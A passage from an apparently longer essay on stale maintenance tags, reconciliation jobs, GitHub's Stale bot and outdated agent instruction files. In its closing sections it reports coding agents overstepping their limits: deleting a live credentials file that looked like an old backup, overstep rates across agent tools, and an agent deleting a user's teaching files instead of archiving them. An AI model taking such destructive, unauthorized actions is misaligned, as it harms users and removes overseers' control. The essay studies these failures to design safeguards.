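Most of the students Bliss and colleagues studied responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If readers instead treat tags this way, obeying them about as often as they are live, the total harm falls from about 7,500 hours to 2,500. A reconciliation job that makes mistakes is therefore easiest to justify where stale tags have already made people careless, and much harder to justify for agents that obey whatever they read.

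The harm a mistaken restart can do also matters. A company can accept a few wrongly removed tags on a test database, where the mistake takes half an hour to repair, but not on a factory machine, which may have a worker inside.

The 2% is also for a single run. If the job runs every night and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 45% chance of clearing the tag on a 30-day migration before the work ends. In practice, it would probably keep making mistakes on the same tags, because their evidence is misleading. When an owner confirms that a tag is live, the job should store the answer and leave the tag alone until an agreed date.

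### Asking before clearing

The company can set the job to query owners about all 136 tags before it removes any. The table is based on an 80% reply rate from owners, with every reply correct.

| Policy | Live tags left | Stale tags left | Live share | Live tags wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No job | 50 | 150 | 25% | 0 |
| Clear at once | 49 | 15 | 77% | 1 |
| Ask, and clear if nobody replies | 49.8 | 15 | 77% | 0.2 on average |
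| Ask, and keep if nobody replies | 50 | 42 | 54% | 0 |

A job that asks before clearing a tag, and clears it if nobody replies, gives nearly the same live share as one that clears tags at once, but makes one mistake in every five runs instead of one in every run. At a minute per reply, answering the questions takes people less than two and a half hours in total. Keeping a tag when nobody replies avoids the mistakes but leaves almost three times as many stale tags. The remaining stale tags are likely to be the oldest ones, whose owners have left. A deputy could decide what to do with those, or the job could change their text to "owner unknown, ask the database manager".

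The company can use different policies for different tags. Clearing on silence may be fine for the test databases, while the orders database should keep its tag until a person has checked it.

### Wikipedia's notices and GitHub's Stale bot

Wikipedia editors rewriting a page can put an "in use" notice at the top to keep others from saving conflicting changes. Koha Community Wiki's version, *Template:In use*, displays the time of the page's last edit and includes a request that readers remove the notice if nobody has edited the page for several hours. That limit is short, but if someone removes the notice too early, two editors probably just have to merge their changes.

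Most of Wikipedia's other maintenance notices stay up until someone removes them by hand. LitWiki's *Help:Maintenance template removal*, a copy of Wikipedia's guidance, tells editors not to remove a notice while the problem or a discussion of it continues, or if they have a conflict of interest. Counts of "in use" notices that outlast the editing are hard to find.

By default, GitHub's Stale bot automatically labels a pull request (a proposed code change) as stale after 60 days without activity and closes it seven days later if there is still none. *Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development* (Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 large projects' first year with the bot with a projection of the previous year's trend.

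The projects closed 15% more requests than predicted in the first month, as the bot worked through the backlog. Over the year, however, they closed 10% fewer and merged 24% fewer, and 14% fewer contributors were active each month. Merged requests got their first review 21% sooner. The study had no comparison group of projects without the bot, so other changes could explain some of these differences. One project, for example, had changed its automatic testing less than a month before it adopted the bot.

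The bot can't tell an abandoned request from one that is waiting for somebody else. In 19 of the 20 projects, the requests it acted on had waited longer between replies than other requests. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (Rahman, Akter and colleagues, 2026) studied 14,234 requests the bot had marked as stale in 19 of the same projects. Comments in the general discussion mostly pointed to missing or late replies and unclear next steps. Comments on particular lines of code often showed that failing tests or incompatible software had held up the work.

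Rahman and colleagues recommend that such bots account for the cause of the silence and that projects make clear who has to act next. A job that checks tags could do the same. If a repair has stopped because the database manager hasn't approved the next step, the job should message the manager rather than the engineer, who would only reply that she is still waiting.

A project can reopen a pull request that the bot closed by mistake, but clearing a live maintenance tag can do irreversible damage. Clearing tags because nobody has responded is therefore riskier than closing pull requests for the same reason.

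The bot also adds to the notices that people have to read. In six projects it acted on more than half of all open requests in an average month, mainly because those projects had set short time limits, not because they had larger backlogs. People didn't comment more on their requests as a result. A job that sends every owner a question every week could likewise become another message that people dismiss. A routine comment may also reset the clock and make a neglected item look current, much as replacing a notice to pilots resets its age in ICAO's counter.

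### Comparing a declaration with the facts

Reconciliation works best when software can measure what someone has declared. In Kubernetes, for example, an administrator declares that three copies of a program should be running. A controller, a program that runs in a loop, counts the copies and starts a third if it finds only two, without having to guess what anyone intended.

A tag marks a database as under repair, but a reconciliation job can't directly observe whether someone is repairing it. The job has to infer this from logins, tickets and half-written files. This is easier when a repair script sends a heartbeat, because the job can check whether the script is running.

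In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) describes a check similar to a controller's. For six weeks, three AI tools edited his personal collection of notes and scripts every day. Some documents stated how many skills (files of instructions for particular tasks) the collection contained, and these numbers went out of date whenever an agent added a skill. He wrote a check that compared the stated number with the files on disk and rejected any change that left a mismatch. When he repeated the task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 left an outdated number in all three runs without the check, and in neither of the two runs with the check where it did the task. The sample is very small, but the mechanism is simple enough to be believable.

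The check only covered what it counted. Each time Hassanzadeh Aliabadi blocked one form of outdated text, another turned up within nine days.

He also had a model audit all the documents once a month, and tested the audit on 47 statements he knew were out of date. A single run by Sonnet 5.5 found about half of them on average, and three runs together found 64%. In every run, at least 93% of the findings were correct. Across nine runs by three models, the audits found 30 of the 37 statements that contradicted another current file, but only two of the five that could be identified only from the change history. An earlier audit by a model had already found 22 of the 47, so the test probably favoured the kinds of error that models notice.

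Given these figures, the worked example seems too optimistic about its job. A job that found half of the 150 stale tags, with 93% of its removals correct, would also clear five or six live ones, and the share of live tags would rise from 25% to only about 37%. Tags with ticket numbers may be easier to judge than text in documents, but a company should still test its own job on tags whose status it knows before letting it clear any.

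A scheduled job can also disrupt the work it is meant to track. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi set a timer to synchronize his files so that agents wouldn't edit old copies. The job set aside and restored unsaved changes 197 times, sometimes causing conflicts while an agent was working, until he made it pause during active sessions.

### How outdated instruction files are

Xu and Wu's experiment showed that agents follow instruction files even when the code contradicts them, so these files are an obvious place to run a reconciliation job. Two figures are often cited to show how badly these files need reconciling.

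In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) ran an existing checker on 612 instruction files in 356 public repositories (project folders with their history). The checker flags any function, file or other piece of code mentioned in an instruction file that existed when the instruction file was first added but has since disappeared. It flagged at least one in 23.0% of the repositories. For example, one project's instruction file still mentioned a conversion script that no longer existed.

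The problem is smaller than the 23% figure suggests, because only 1.27% of the 18,048 names were dead and half of the affected repositories had just one. One of the researchers inspected 50 flagged names and found that 32 were in fact dead. Most of the others were false alarms, such as ordinary English words that had once appeared in the code. The checker also misses names that someone added in a later edit, so the true share of affected repositories could be higher or lower than 23%.

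*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* reports a similar result for 41,090 mentions of folders and files. A raw check failed to find about 5% of them, but after reviewing a sample by hand, the researchers estimated that 2.2% were real errors. So about 98% of the mentions were accurate, compared with about half of the silencing comments that Hu and colleagues studied.

By the end of the study, developers or their agents had fixed 61% of the mentions that became outdated when someone moved or deleted a folder. They made most of these fixes in the same change that moved the code. The remaining mentions were still there and had typically been wrong for 59 days, which is a good reason to run the check whenever the code changes instead of once a month. More than half of the real errors had been wrong from the day someone wrote them, and a checker that looks only for names that have disappeared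 can't find those.

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 441 company repositories, developers had never modified 73.8% of the AI configuration files after first committing them. Only 217 of the repositories had any such file. The history covered about 14 months, so some files had little time to change. An unmodified file also isn't necessarily outdated, since an instruction like "Run the tests before you commit" may stay valid for years.

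*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* found that only 38% of instruction files in the open-source projects it studied had never changed. This isn't directly comparable to the company figure, which also includes tool settings and descriptions of individual agents.

Large projects with active maintainers also have outdated files, though sometimes briefly. Xu and Wu found that a file for agents at Supabase, a database company, listed version 18 of the React library for 13 days after the company's dashboard moved to version 19. A file in the Codex CLI project contained an instruction for agents to update a deleted document for 24 days. A checker for dead names could have caught the reference to the deleted document, but it would have missed the React version unless it also compared version numbers.

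Such checkers are even less useful for maintenance tags. The orders database still exists seven months after the engineer's repair, so every name in the tag "orders database under repair, do not restart" is still valid. Team conventions and the reasons behind a ban are also hard to check by searching the code.

Sometimes a company can test whether a notice is still needed by removing it from a copy of the files or system. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had written a rule telling agents to check for a newer decision before quoting an old one. He deleted the rule in a copy of his files and repeated the task that had once gone wrong, and Sonnet 5.5 still checked for the newer decision in all three runs. His 30 main test runs, which covered five past failures, took ten minutes in total and cost about $3.55. Three runs are too few to show that a rule is unnecessary, but an administrator could test the old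 "do not upgrade" label in the same way, by upgrading a copy of the server and checking whether anything people still use stops working.

### Agents as the cleaners

An agent could sort tags better than a simple program in some cases, because it can read the discussion on a ticket, not just whether the ticket is open or closed. The danger is that it will judge a tag by how old it looks.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of mistake. In one task, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder with five files. Two are rubbish and two belong to the project. The fifth, named ".env.old", looks like an outdated backup but holds the only copy of the live system's credentials. Three of the four agents deleted it. A careful agent would have removed the rubbish and asked about the rest.

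The full test had 500 tasks and about 7,500 runs with six models. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the agent software, so asking first probably matters more than the choice of model. Qu and colleagues put a trap in every task, so these aren't the rates to expect in ordinary work, and newer models may do better.

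Spelling out permissions also helped. In one set of tasks, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what the user had authorized. When the researchers removed that passage and changed nothing else, it overstepped 17.1% of the time. They consider such a passage a flaw in a test, because the agent can match its actions to the text instead of working out the limits for itself. That same effect is useful to a company, which should give the agent a list of the tags it may clear and the evidence it needs for each, rather than just asking it to "remove the old labels".

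The agents in the tidying task had little to gain from deleting the credentials. But an agent trying to restart a database has a conflict of interest when it judges the database's label, and it decides which evidence to collect and when to stop looking. Wikipedia's rule for editors with a conflict of interest would suit agents too.

The company should therefore give the decision to a separate job whose own task doesn't depend on the restart. If an agent runs that job, it should collect its own evidence from the ticket and the database, because a summary from the blocked agent may leave out signs that the repair is unfinished. The company should ask the agent "is this label live?" without mentioning the restart. Two agents on the same model may still make the same mistake, so a person should decide about important databases.

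The cleaner also shouldn't be able to delete anything. It needs permission only to move a tag to an archive. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists a user's report that Claude Code, while reorganizing folders, deleted years of teaching materials instead of archiving the files it couldn't sort. Another report describes a user who approved each deletion command without reading it. These are individual complaints, but they suggest that an approval prompt is a poor substitute for a way to undo the action. The software that moves the tag should write the log entry, so the record doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did.
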